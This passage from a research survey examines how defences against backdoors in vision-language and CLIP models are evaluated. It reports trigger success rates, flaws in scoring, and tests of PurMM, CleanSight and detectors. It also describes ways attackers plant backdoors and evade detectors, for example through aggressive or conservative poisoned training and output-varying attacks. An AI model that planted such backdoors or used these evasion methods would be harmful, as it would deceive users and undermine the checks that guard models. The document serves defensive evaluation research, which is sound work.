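| The word "BadMagic" | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 73.0% | 98.4% |
| Small noise patch (BadNets) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32.3% | 17.1% | 0.6% |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.0% | 25.1% | 8.6% |
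| Faint cartoon overlay (Blended) | 97.3% | 93.5% | 95.4% | 70.2% | 93.8% |
| "BadMagic" and the patch together | 100.0% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 77.5% | 98.7% |

On both models, every text trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) above 97% for every goal except concept substitution, where the ASR ranged from 18% to 78%. The ASR of image triggers ranged from 0% to 100% and depended more on the model. For example, the overlay's ASR for injection was 93.5% on LLaVA but 29.9% on Qwen2.5-VL.

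The patch failed on LLaVA at a poisoning rate of 1% because too little of the training data was poisoned. At 5%, the patch caused the fixed refusal 99.0% of the time. A defence tested against the 1% version would have almost no backdoor behaviour to remove.

The combined trigger also depends less on the image than it seems to. For the refusal goal, the word alone succeeded every time and the patch alone never did, so a test with both would be a poor measure of how a defence handles the patch. An attacker can make a model depend on both parts by adding training examples that pair only one part with a normal response. With such examples, the VL-Trojan attack on LLaVA succeeded 98.8% of the time with both parts, 9.3% with the text alone and never with the image alone.

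### Scoring an attack on free text

*BackdoorVLM* has a different rule for each goal. For refusal, the whole response must match the attacker's text exactly. For injection, the response must end with the attacker's sentence. The jailbreak rule checks for standard openings, "Sure, here is" for compliance and "I'm sorry, but" for refusal. The rules for the other two goals check for a keyword.

A strict matching rule can make a defence look better than it is. If a defence only changes a few words of a model's refusal, exact matching gives an ASR of zero even though the user still gets no answer. It could also miss harmful instructions that lack the expected opening. A simple keyword rule can make a defence look worse than it is, because it would count "this is not the Mona Lisa" as a successful attack.

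Another option is to have a second model judge each response. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) does this for a related task, using GPT-4o mini to decide whether an answer acknowledges that an image is missing. A judge can recognise a reworded refusal, but it also makes mistakes, so a tester would need to compare a sample of its decisions with human ones and use the same judge for every defence.

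The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on how many attempts the tester makes per example. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* proposes an attack triggered by a mismatch between the question and the image, such as a question about a red curtain when the curtain is white. The tester tries several mismatches for each example, and the main ASR counts the example as a success if at least one works. If each of three independent attempts worked half the time, this ASR would be 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. The paper also defines a "full" ASR, the share of all attempts that work, which would be 50%.

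For jailbreaks, the ASR needs a baseline because models sometimes comply with harmful requests anyway. These are the compliance rates in *BackdoorVLM*:

| Model and attack | Original model, no trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, patch | 35.6% | 26.1% | 32.3% |
| LLaVA, overlay | 35.6% | 0.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, patch | 7.5% | 15.4% | 37.2% |
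| Qwen2.5-VL, overlay | 7.5% | 5.6% | 69.0% |

The patch's ASR of 32.3% on LLaVA overstates the attack's success, because the original model complied 35.6% of the time with no poison and no trigger. The patch trigger raised the poisoned model's compliance rate by only 6.2 points, compared with 95.4 points for the overlay. A defence that perfectly restored the original LLaVA would therefore raise the patch's measured ASR from 32.3% to about 35.6%.

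The original model isn't an ideal baseline either. The poisoned training data for jailbreaks include refusals of harmful requests that lack the trigger, which probably explains why the overlay model never complied with such requests. A fairer baseline would be a model trained on those refusals but not on any triggered examples.

Comparing triggered and untriggered inputs is also useful for other goals. With the patch trigger, the poisoned LLaVA called cars bananas on 17.1% of triggered inputs and 11.2% of untriggered ones. The original model never made this error, so the poisoning caused the errors, but most of them didn't depend on the trigger.

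### What a caption score rewards

CIDEr compares a model's caption with human-written ones by looking for short sequences of words they share. COCO has five human-written captions per image, averaging about ten words each. Yang and colleagues show two outputs for one photograph: "A motorcycle is parked in front of a green door" and "This image shows a motorcycle parked in front of a green door". They are equally accurate, but the second would probably score lower because COCO captions seldom begin with "This image shows".

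The utility results in *BackdoorVLM* show how large an effect wording can have. The ranges cover all the attacks at a poisoning rate of about 1%.

| Model | COCO CIDEr, original | COCO CIDEr, after poisoned fine-tuning | VQAv2 score, original | VQAv2 score, after poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 106.1 | 125.6–126.8 | 76.7 | 75.1–75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.6 | 136.2–138.5 | 83.1 | 81.5–81.9 |

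Qwen2.5-VL's caption score more than tripled, probably because the model learned to write short captions in the style of the COCO captions in its training data. The paper warns that CIDEr can change substantially after fine-tuning because of format and style. The model is unlikely to have become much better at interpreting images, since its image encoder didn't change and its question-answering score fell slightly.

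A gain of this size can hide damage. Suppose that learning the style adds 105 points, while the poison makes the captions less accurate and subtracts 5. The table would show only an improvement of 100 points.

The comparison model suggested earlier for CLIP would solve this problem. It gets the same fine-tuning, but with the poisoned examples restored to their clean form. Both models would learn COCO's style, so any remaining gap between them would be easier to attribute to the poison. The comparison would also show how much of the drop in question-answering scores comes from fine-tuning. Most of it probably does, since the drop was almost the same whether an attack worked or failed completely.

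Some studies already include such a model. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* uses a poisoning rate of 0% as its baseline, and Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA without poison. Their model had a CIDEr score of 125.2, close to the score of about 126 for the poisoned LLaVA models in *BackdoorVLM*. The training differed in other ways, but the similar scores support the explanation based on style.

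Repairing a model can also change its style. Yang and colleagues took a LLaVA model with a patch backdoor and trained it further on 1,000 clean examples. On COCO, CIDEr rose from 121.5 to 134.6, so by that measure the model had improved, but the backdoor was almost intact, with the ASR falling only from 99.4% to 98.4%. When they did the same on VQAv2, the question-answering score fell from 76.9 to 67.1 and the ASR rose from 92.3% to 99.2%.

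The paper's own repair method, OrthoPurify, was also sensitive to wording. In one test, the defender's clean examples used the same images but had captions averaging 4.3 words instead of 10.3. The ASR was 0% in both cases, but CIDEr was 112.0 with the short captions and 125.9 with the usual ones. Caption style may not be the only reason for the lower score, because the short captions could also make it harder to identify which changes to the model were harmless.

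Yang and colleagues then applied OrthoPurify to models that had never been poisoned. LLaVA's CIDEr score rose from 125.2 to 133.1, while its VQAv2 score fell from 71.0 to 66.9. Judging by the captioning score alone, OrthoPurify would seem to improve an unpoisoned model, but the VQAv2 score suggests that it also does some harm. Yang and colleagues describe the harm as negligible, though a loss of four points could matter to someone who uses the model to answer questions.

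### Questions that need no image

Question answering avoids most of the problem with style, because the answers are usually only a few words long. VQAv2 has ten human answers per question, and a model's answer gets roughly full marks if at least three people gave it. But the question can give away the answer. Someone who hears "What colour is the banana?" without seeing the image will probably guess "yellow" and will often be right.

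According to *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), researchers noticed early on that models exploit such patterns instead of using the image. VQAv2, released in 2017, was designed to correct this. It pairs many questions with two similar images that have different answers. This reduces the bias, but a model that always answers "yes" still gets one question right in each yes/no pair.

Later tests suggest that much of the bias remains. *DatBench* (2026), which evaluated 27 models, found that language patterns alone were enough to answer over 70% of VQAv2 questions correctly. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, five models answered 4,751 questions from a different benchmark with the images removed. For 46.1% of them, at least one model gave the right answer.

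A share based on "at least one model" is higher than any single model's accuracy. *DatBench* gives the formula for random guessing. If M models each guess among N options, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{M}$$

If five models each guess among four options, the chance that at least one is right is 76%, although each model is right only 25% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply directly to the 46.1%, which covers several question formats and models that sometimes declined to answer. But neither figure measures the accuracy of a single model without images.

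In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. Across four leading models and six benchmarks, this ratio averaged 70–80%. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, without seeing any X-rays, it scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average.

The MMStar benchmark is designed to avoid this problem by including only questions that need the image. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that a model scored 24.2% on it without the images, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On MMMU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images.

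A chance-level score doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of shortcuts, because a model may still learn them through training. The same model also scored about 25% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning. After training on the text of similar questions and answers, it gained 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar. Backdoor researchers often fine-tune a model on the same benchmark they later use to test it, which gives the model a chance to learn such shortcuts.

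### How PurMM and CleanSight were tested

Two recent defences work while the model is in use and leave its weights unchanged. Both rely on attention, which is how much each piece of the input counts when the model produces the next word. The model divides an image into pieces called image tokens, and a trigger tends to draw attention to the tokens it covers.

*PurMM* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups the image tokens by how much attention they receive and treats the group with the most attention as suspicious. It narrows this group to the tokens in or next to areas that also attract attention in the model's deeper layers. It then sets those tokens to zero, and the model answers again.

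PurMM was tested on two question-answering datasets, ScienceQA and IconQA, and on Flickr30k captions. The trigger was a black square in the centre of the image, the poisoning rate was 10%, and the target output was a sentence refusing to answer. Answers were scored by accuracy and captions by CIDEr.

| Model and dataset | Clean score before | Clean score after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
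| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 87.3 | 84.6 | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA, IconQA | 82.3 | 80.1 | 84.4% | 4.0% |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 71.2 | 66.2 | 83.0% | 5.4% |
| InternVL, ScienceQA | 97.9 | 90.3 | 97.5% | 8.5% |
| InternVL, IconQA | 97.2 | 93.9 | 93.1% | 31.5% |
| InternVL, Flickr30k | 47.8 | 46.2 | 85.5% | 27.3% |

PurMM works well on LLaVA but less well on InternVL, where the trigger still succeeds about 30% of the time on two of the three datasets. Jiang and colleagues also measured LLaVA's accuracy on triggered inputs, which rose from 0.4% to 83.9% on ScienceQA after the defence. Like robust accuracy for classifiers, this measure gives stronger evidence than a low ASR alone.

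Their summary score is less informative. It averages the clean score with 100 minus the ASR:

$$\text{TP}=\frac{\text{CP}+(100-\text{ASR})}{2}$$

A model that never produced any output would have a clean score (CP) of 0 and an ASR of 0, which gives a TP of 50. On ScienceQA with LLaVA, that is higher than the TP of the undefended model (43.9) and of all five rival methods. For captions, the formula also treats CIDEr as a percentage, although CIDEr can exceed 100.

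Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, propose a similar defence called CleanSight. For several middle layers of the model, it computes

$$S=\frac{\text{attention to the image tokens}}{\text{attention to the words of the prompt}}$$

and compares the results with those for 200 clean examples. If an input differs more than about 99% of the clean examples do, CleanSight removes its most-attended image tokens from the later layers.

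The main tests used LLaVA with six attacks on VQAv2, OK-VQA, COCO and Flickr8k. Half of the 3,000 training examples carried the trigger. In all 24 combinations of attack and dataset, the attack success rate was at least 92% without a defence and at most 4.7% with CleanSight. Clean scores mostly stayed close to those of the undefended models, but not for the VLOOD attack. With that attack, the score fell from 66.5 to 53.3 on OK-VQA and from 104.2 to 85.9 on Flickr8k, but rose from 53.7 to 65.0 on VQAv2.

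Yang and colleagues retested PurMM and CleanSight on COCO with the original code and default settings. Both defences reduced the patch's ASR to 0%, but against TrojVLM, PurMM left an ASR of 50.0% and CleanSight left 11.7%. In Zhang and colleagues' own COCO test, CleanSight had reduced TrojVLM's ASR to 0%. The poisoning rate could explain the difference between CleanSight's two results, since the retest used 10% instead of 50%.

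The main comparisons for both defences include the undefended poisoned model, but not an unpoisoned model with the same fine-tuning or a test with the image removed. Testing without the image would be especially useful for ScienceQA-style questions. For example, an illustration in *PurMM* includes the question "Which cones make pollen?" with "pollinated cones" and "male cones" as possible answers, which someone who knows a little botany could answer without the picture.

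### Could a defence weaken vision and keep its score?

An image trigger can reach the language model only through the image tokens. A defence that makes the model rely less on those tokens could therefore weaken the backdoor, but the model would also use less of the information in every clean image. It would still answer questions that can be answered from their text alone, so its clean score would fall by less than its ability to use images.

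Suppose a model scores 75% with images and 50% without them, so the images add 25 points. If a defence removes 20% of that benefit, the score falls by 5 points to 70%, which is a drop of only about 7% from the original score.

Further training on clean examples, meant to repair the model, might also teach it to guess better from the text. If its accuracy without images rose from 50% to 60% while its score with images stayed at 75%, the unchanged score would not show that the images' contribution had fallen from 25 points to 15.

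There seems to be no direct test of whether this happens with a backdoor defence, so the argument is an inference. The closest evidence comes from a version of CleanSight that skips the detection step and removes the most-attended image tokens from every input. For three attacks on VQAv2, the ASR was 0% and the model kept 79% to 86% of the clean score it had with the full method. So a model can lose many image tokens and still score fairly well. But the model may not have been guessing from the text, because it could have used the image in earlier layers, before CleanSight removed the tokens.

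Jiang and colleagues found something similar when they set a random 20% of the image tokens to zero. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 81.9% on IconQA and from 87.3% to 84.4% on ScienceQA. Neighbouring tokens often carry similar information, so the small size of these drops could reflect repetition in the images as well as clues in the questions.

But weakening a model's vision doesn't always weaken a backdoor. The random deletion left the ASR on ScienceQA at 99.2%. When Zhang and colleagues removed a random 90% of the tokens from suspicious inputs, the ASR was still 99% to 100%. The concern therefore applies mainly to defences that remove or suppress the tokens the model attends to most, which may include important parts of a clean image.

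A blank-image control could test for the problem. The tester would run the undefended and defended models on the same clean questions, once with the real images and once with blank ones, and compute

$$R=\frac{A_{\text{defended, real}}-A_{\text{defended, blank}}}{A_{\text{undefended, real}}-A_{\text{undefended, blank}}}$$

where A is accuracy. R is the share of the images' contribution that survives the defence. In the first example it is 20/25, or 80%, and in the second it is 15/25, or 60%. A low R isn't proof of damage, because images naturally add less when a model gets better at guessing from the text. The tester could follow up with questions that need the image, such as those in MMStar.

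The prompt should be the same for real and blank images, because Asadi and colleagues found that models did markedly worse when the prompt told them that the image was missing and asked them to guess. Models might also respond unusually to a blank image, so it would help to repeat the test with photographs from other questions.

Testers should look at a model's answers as well as its accuracy. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that some models' scores did not drop much without images because the models kept giving the same answer, which was often correct.

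Captioning tests need this control less. Yang and colleagues' instruction for COCO, "Describe this image in a short sentence", gives no clues about what the photograph shows.

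## Which practices support a claim that a defence generalises?

A defence generalises if it keeps working on data, models and attacks that its developers did not use. No set of tests can cover all of these, but testers can rule out some common reasons why a defence that scores well might fail elsewhere.

Many of those reasons apply to computer security in general. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. The papers use machine learning for tasks such as detecting malware, and every one contained at least three of the mistakes. In 90% of them, at least some of the data did not represent the real problem well. In 73%, a model had learned from information that would not be available in practice.

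The practices below cover datasets first, then tests. Some are supported by experiments in which skipping the practice changed a result. For others there is only argument, because nobody seems to have measured how much difference they make.

### Building the datasets

Testers should publish a list of their files, with a hash for each, and mark which examples they poisoned. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The list would show where two groups' copies of CC3M differ because of dead links, a problem that Huang and colleagues ran into, and the hashes would reveal whether someone had swapped a picture since the list came out. Abad and colleagues recommend that every paper on a backdoor defence come with source code, as about 80% of those they surveyed do, but code can't restore missing images. There seems to be no experiment that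 runs one defence on two incomplete copies of CC3M, so the case for hashes rests on reasoning rather than test results.

Before adding any poison, testers should search the training pool for duplicates and accidental triggers. Otherwise they will count accidental triggers as clean data. The simplest search is for near-identical images with the same caption. Testers can also train a model on the untouched pool and inspect the images that a filter ranks as most suspicious. Huang and colleagues found the birthday cakes in CC3M this way. The ranking took them 15 minutes on four GPUs, but training the model took about 100 GPU-hours.

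An audit is harder when the starting model is OpenAI's CLIP, because OpenAI has not released the training data. Testers can still search the model itself. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with AMDET, their detector for backdoors in the text encoders of CLIP and similar models. They found an embedding, corresponding to no real word, that made the output of OpenAI's official text encoder nearly the same whatever else was in the sentence. An image generator using that encoder then produced almost the same picture each time. They attribute this to a general weakness in the model, not to an attack.

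It would be better to keep the duplicates an audit finds, put them in a separate category and report what the defence does with them. Deleting everything the audit finds would make the pool cleaner than real web data and the test too easy. Arp and colleagues warn against removing examples with uncertain labels from test data for a similar reason.

Targets should range from common to rare concepts. For CC3M, testers could sort concepts into those with fewer than 100 captions, those with 100 to 10,000 and those with more, then pick targets from each group. If every test uses a common target, a defence that fails on rare ones can look reliable. Experiments with uneven class sizes support this for image classifiers, but the argument for CLIP is still by analogy.

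The data should also come from several sources, and each source should supply both clean and poisoned examples. Arp and colleagues showed why by training malware detectors on 10,000 harmless apps from the Google Play store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores, then repeating the test with malicious apps from Google Play. One detector, DREBIN, caught 96.4% of the malware in the first test but 84.6% in the second. One of the five features that most strongly suggested a harmless app was the web address play.google.com, so the detector had partly learned where apps came from. A backdoor filter could likewise learn to recognise the source of the data if all the poisoned pairs came from one collection and most of the clean ones from another.

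The same goes for any extra data the defender uses. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that detectors which rely on a small auxiliary dataset are highly sensitive to how closely it resembles the encoder's original training data. Testing with only one well-matched dataset would hide this weakness.

Testing a defence on a range of tasks also matters. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme that tested backdoor detectors on image classifiers, language models, game-playing agents and malware detectors. Techniques that worked for one kind of model often failed for another, and adapting them took significant work.

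Finally, developers should not see some of the datasets and triggers until they have finished tuning the defence. In the TrojAI programme, the US standards agency NIST ran the teams' detectors on models the teams could not inspect. But teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours, so they could adapt to the hidden models by trial and error. NIST therefore kept a further set of models to measure how much this trial and error had inflated the scores.

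When Wang and colleagues tightened one of AMDET's thresholds, precision (the share of flagged models that really had a backdoor) rose from 63% to 78%, while recall (the share of backdoored models it caught) fell from 100% to 90%. A developer who chooses the threshold that scores best on the test models will slightly overstate how well the defence works.

A defence that handles familiar triggers and targets can also fail against new ones. *Phantasia* (2026) adapts two defences from other kinds of model and finds that they reliably detect many existing attacks on generative vision-language models. It then introduces an attack that evades current defences. The attack makes the model answer a question chosen by the attacker, so the response changes with the image and contains no fixed phrase for a defence to look for.

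### Running the tests

Testers should run the defence on models that contain no backdoor, as Abad and colleagues recommend. Otherwise they may blame the attack for damage the defence caused. In Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests without poisoning, clean accuracy averaged 39.6% with I-BAU and 12.6% with Metasift. The averages were almost the same at a poisoning rate of 1%, so the defences evidently caused the damage.

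Testing a detector on unpoisoned models shows how often it raises false alarms. Wang and colleagues tested the detector AMDET on 1,800 backdoored models and 1,800 that had received only harmless extra training. In one of the tests on CLIP, precision was 87.3% and recall was 91.7%. If that test used 300 models of each kind, as it appears to have, these figures correspond to 275 correct detections and 40 false alarms.

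Those results look good when half the models have backdoors. If only 1% did, a user who checked 10,000 models would catch about 92 of the 100 backdoored ones and wrongly flag about 1,320 others, so only about one flagged model in 15 would have a backdoor. Arp and colleagues call ignoring this effect the base rate fallacy. The false-alarm rate also depends on the model. AMDET's precision was 100% on SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, so it flagged no clean models there.

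Testers also need to report the undefended attack success rate (ASR) in every setting, which Abad and colleagues found that many papers omit. Without it, readers may credit the defence when the attack never worked. The TrojAI programme built the undefended ASR into its main score for repair methods, called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

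CleanCLIP's repair of OpenAI's model, which left an ASR of 17%, scores 0.80. A repair that leaves an ASR of 5% and doesn't change accuracy would score 0.95 if the ASR was 99.2% beforehand, but only 0.35 if it was 7.68%. Deleting the target from the list of classes would score nearly 1, so testers should also report robust accuracy.

A single target, trigger or training run can give an unrepresentative result, so testers should vary all three. They can repeat a run with a different seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Abad and colleagues recommend reporting the average over repeated runs and a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation. ASRs were unstable across their own repeated runs, which supports this recommendation.

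Abad and colleagues consider the variety of triggers more important than their number. A trigger can be hard to notice in the image, in the model's embeddings or in its weights. WaNet's warping, for example, is hard to see in an image but easy to notice inside the model. They also advise including simple attacks in the test, because a defence built for difficult attacks may fail on easy ones. In their CIFAR-100 runs, the old BadNets patch still had an attack success rate of 93.8% against one filter, Compatibility Clustering.

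Attackers can also vary how intensively they train the model on poisoned data. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with three detectors, two text-classification datasets and three kinds of trigger. On a standard benchmark, the detectors caught 69% to 81% of backdoored models.

Yan and colleagues then planted backdoors of their own. The usual training used a poisoning rate of 3% and stopped once the ASR reached 70%. "Conservative" training lowered the poisoning rate and the learning rate, while "aggressive" training raised the learning rate and continued for 200 passes through the data. Both changes made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In one case, a detector's success rate fell from 100% to 0%.

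Aggressive and conservative training work in different ways. Two of the detectors search step by step for a trigger, following changes in the model's loss. After aggressive training, the loss hardly changes until the search is very close to the real trigger, so the search has little to guide it. After conservative training, the search can find the trigger, but the trigger's effect is too weak to look suspicious.

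These were text-only models with about the simplest possible task, so the figures may not carry over to CLIP. But the experiment shows that a benchmark can include many triggers and still miss an easy way for attackers to avoid detection.

Evaluations should report the worst result alongside the average, because an attacker can choose the setting where the defence is weakest. For example, PICCOLO, a detector that caught 81% of backdoored models on the standard benchmark, caught almost none on one of Yan and colleagues' two datasets, even with the usual training.

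The worst result also needs careful interpretation, because it is partly due to chance. Suppose a defence has a true ASR of 20% in all 24 settings, and the results vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 6 points. The highest of the 24 results would then average around 32%. Testers should therefore repeat the worst setting with new seeds before reporting it as a weakness.

Lastly, testers should try attacks designed by someone who knows how the defence works. Arp and colleagues consider this a mandatory part of security research, because real attackers look for weaknesses. About 58% of the defence papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed consider such an attacker. (Their introduction gives a bleaker picture, that such tests almost never happen, which doesn't fit this figure.)

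Wang and colleagues tested AMDET this way. AMDET searches for inputs that make the embeddings of all the words in a sentence unusually similar, so they trained backdoored models with a penalty on that similarity. The attack still worked at least 97.5% of the time, and AMDET detected 96% to 97% of the models. This is encouraging, but it covers only one way of avoiding the detector. Yan and colleagues' results suggest that tests should also vary the attacker's training settings.

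To make comparisons fair, Abad and colleagues also recommend that testers put equal effort into tuning each defence or use default settings for all of them. Otherwise, a new method can outperform the others merely because it has better settings. They also recommend reporting running time, which only about 5% of the surveyed papers do. A defence that works well on a small dataset doesn't generalise in practice to a large one if it takes too long to run on it.

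### A worked design with 72 models

Suppose a tester wants to evaluate a defence for CLIP using two training pools, three targets, four triggers and three seeds. That makes

$$2\times3\times4\times3=72$$

poisoned models. Huang and colleagues report that training one CLIP model on CC3M takes about 100 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, so the total is 7,200 GPU-hours, or more than five weeks on a machine with eight of them. By comparison, they estimate that reproducing their entire study would take 6,700.

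The real total would be higher. Each pool also needs three never-poisoned models, one per seed, which adds 600 GPU-hours across the two. If the second pool is the larger CC12M, for which Huang and colleagues report 400 GPU-hours per model, the 72 poisoned models alone take 18,000. Testing a filter takes more compute than testing a repair method, because the tester has to train each model again on the filtered data. This adds 7,200 GPU-hours for two pools the size of CC3M.

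Competing repair methods can all start from copies of the same 72 models, so groups that publish their poisoned models save others most of the expense. Abad and colleagues also call for a public list of baseline results so that researchers don't keep repeating each other's experiments.

There are several cheaper designs:

| Design | Poisoned models | GPU-hours | What the tester loses |
|---|---|---|---|
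| All 24 combinations of pool, target and trigger, three seeds each | 72 | 7,200 | – |
| All 24 combinations once, with two extra seeds for four of them | 32 | 3,200 | Chance variation is known for only four combinations |
| Half of the combinations, three seeds each | 36 | 3,600 | The worst combination may be one of the 12 left out |
| All 72 models, fine-tuned from OpenAI's CLIP | 72 | about 520 | No evidence about poison in the original training data |
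| The 72 fine-tuned models and eight trained from scratch | 80 | about 1,320 | Only a rough check on whether the fine-tuned results carry over |

The fine-tuning time is an estimate. Huang and colleagues trained their models for 30 passes on 2.3 million pairs, or 69 million examples. Ten passes on 500,000 pairs would use 5 million examples, about 7% as many, so fine-tuning would take about 7 GPU-hours per model if time is proportional to the number of examples.

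A tester who tries only half of the combinations of pool, target and trigger should choose them so that every target appears with every trigger and both pools appear equally often. The results would still show roughly how much each factor matters on average. But if the defence fails on only one combination, the tester has an even chance of missing the failure.

Fine-tuning saves the most compute and let Wang and colleagues test 3,600 models, but all the models start from the same weights. Reese and colleagues explain that models fine-tuned from one source tend to stay similar, which makes backdoors significantly easier to find for detectors that examine weights. For this reason, the TrojAI programme trained models from scratch where it could. Different seeds also add less variety when every model has the same starting point.

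The design in the last row probably gives the most useful evidence for the amount of training it requires. The tester could use the fine-tuned models to find which triggers and targets the defence handles worst, then train eight models from scratch, one for each trigger in each pool, using the hardest target. If the order of difficulty among the triggers is different in those eight models, the fine-tuned results are a poor guide to how the defence performs on models poisoned from the start.

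### What counts as one piece of evidence?

ImageNet has 50,000 test images, which makes the ASR of any one model very precise. If the ASR is 10%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times0.9}{50{,}000}}\approx0.0013$$

or about 0.13 percentage points. A million more ImageNet photographs would reduce it further without showing anything about X-rays, or even about a second model trained in the same way.

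For a claim about other datasets, the unit of evidence is a dataset. For a claim about other triggers, it is a trigger. The 72-model design therefore provides 72 training runs but only four triggers, three targets and two pools. If these were random samples from the pools, targets and triggers of interest, and their effects simply added up, the standard error of the average ASR would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{pool}}^2}{2}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{target}}^2}{3}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{trigger}}^2}{4}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{72}}$$

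where each σ is the standard deviation of ASR from one pool, target, trigger or seed to the next. Suppose these are 10, 8, 12 and 6 points. The standard error is then 10.4 points. Using ten seeds instead of three would raise the number of models to 240 and leave the standard error at 10.4. Using four pools with one seed each would take only 48 models and lower it to 9.1.

With a fixed budget, adding pools would therefore be better than adding seeds, at least for estimating the average. Some repeats are still necessary, because a tester who runs each combination only once can't tell a real difference between two targets from chance.

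A similar calculation applies to counts of successes. Suppose a tester decides in advance what counts as success, such as an ASR within 5 points of a never-poisoned model's, and the defence succeeds in all of n independently drawn settings. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes that chance 5%:

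$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a defence succeeds in all ten settings tested, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 26%, so it could still fail in about a quarter of all settings. Bringing the limit below 5% would take 59 successes in a row. If the defence is tested on only two pools and succeeds on both, the limit is 78%.

Even these limits are optimistic, because researchers don't choose benchmarks at random. They use CC3M, COCO and Flickr30K because these datasets are public and familiar, and make results easy to compare with earlier papers. All three consist mostly of everyday photographs, so they are not independent tests. Developers may also have chosen the defence's settings using the same datasets. No formula can correct for this, so a tester should name the datasets instead of quoting a failure rate for datasets in general.

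### Matching the claim to the evidence

The wording of a claim should go no further than the settings that the tester varied. These are some possible claims and the least evidence each one needs:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| "The defence lowered the ASR from 95% to 17% on one model." | ASR and clean accuracy before and after, on that model |
| "The defence removed the backdoor, and extra training alone would not have." | The same extra training without the step that is special to the defence |
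| "It works against these four triggers and three targets." | ASR with and without the defence for every combination, several seeds, and the worst result |
| "It works on models trained on CC3M and on CC12M." | Separate results for each pool, with all settings fixed before the test on the second one |
| "It works on data and triggers that we did not use to develop it." | Datasets and triggers that the developers first saw in the final test |
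| "It is safe to use on a model that may have no backdoor." | Accuracy after the defence, or the false-alarm rate, on many never-poisoned models |
| "It preserves the model's ability to use images." | Question-answering accuracy with real and blank images, before and after |
| "It resists attackers who know how it works." | Several attacks designed to defeat it, with a description of what the attackers could see and change |
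| "It works on chest X-rays." | Attacks that succeed on X-rays without the defence, and X-rays from several hospitals |
| "It works against every backdoor." | A mathematical proof and its assumptions, since no number of tests is enough |

For example, *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* tests its defence on three generative models of different designs (OpenFlamingo, Otter and BLIP-2) to check that it generalises. The tests use six varied attacks and two datasets, COCO and Flickr30K. These results reasonably support the claim that the defence works on several model designs and against several kinds of trigger. An accurate summary would limit that claim to everyday photographs, because both datasets consist of them.
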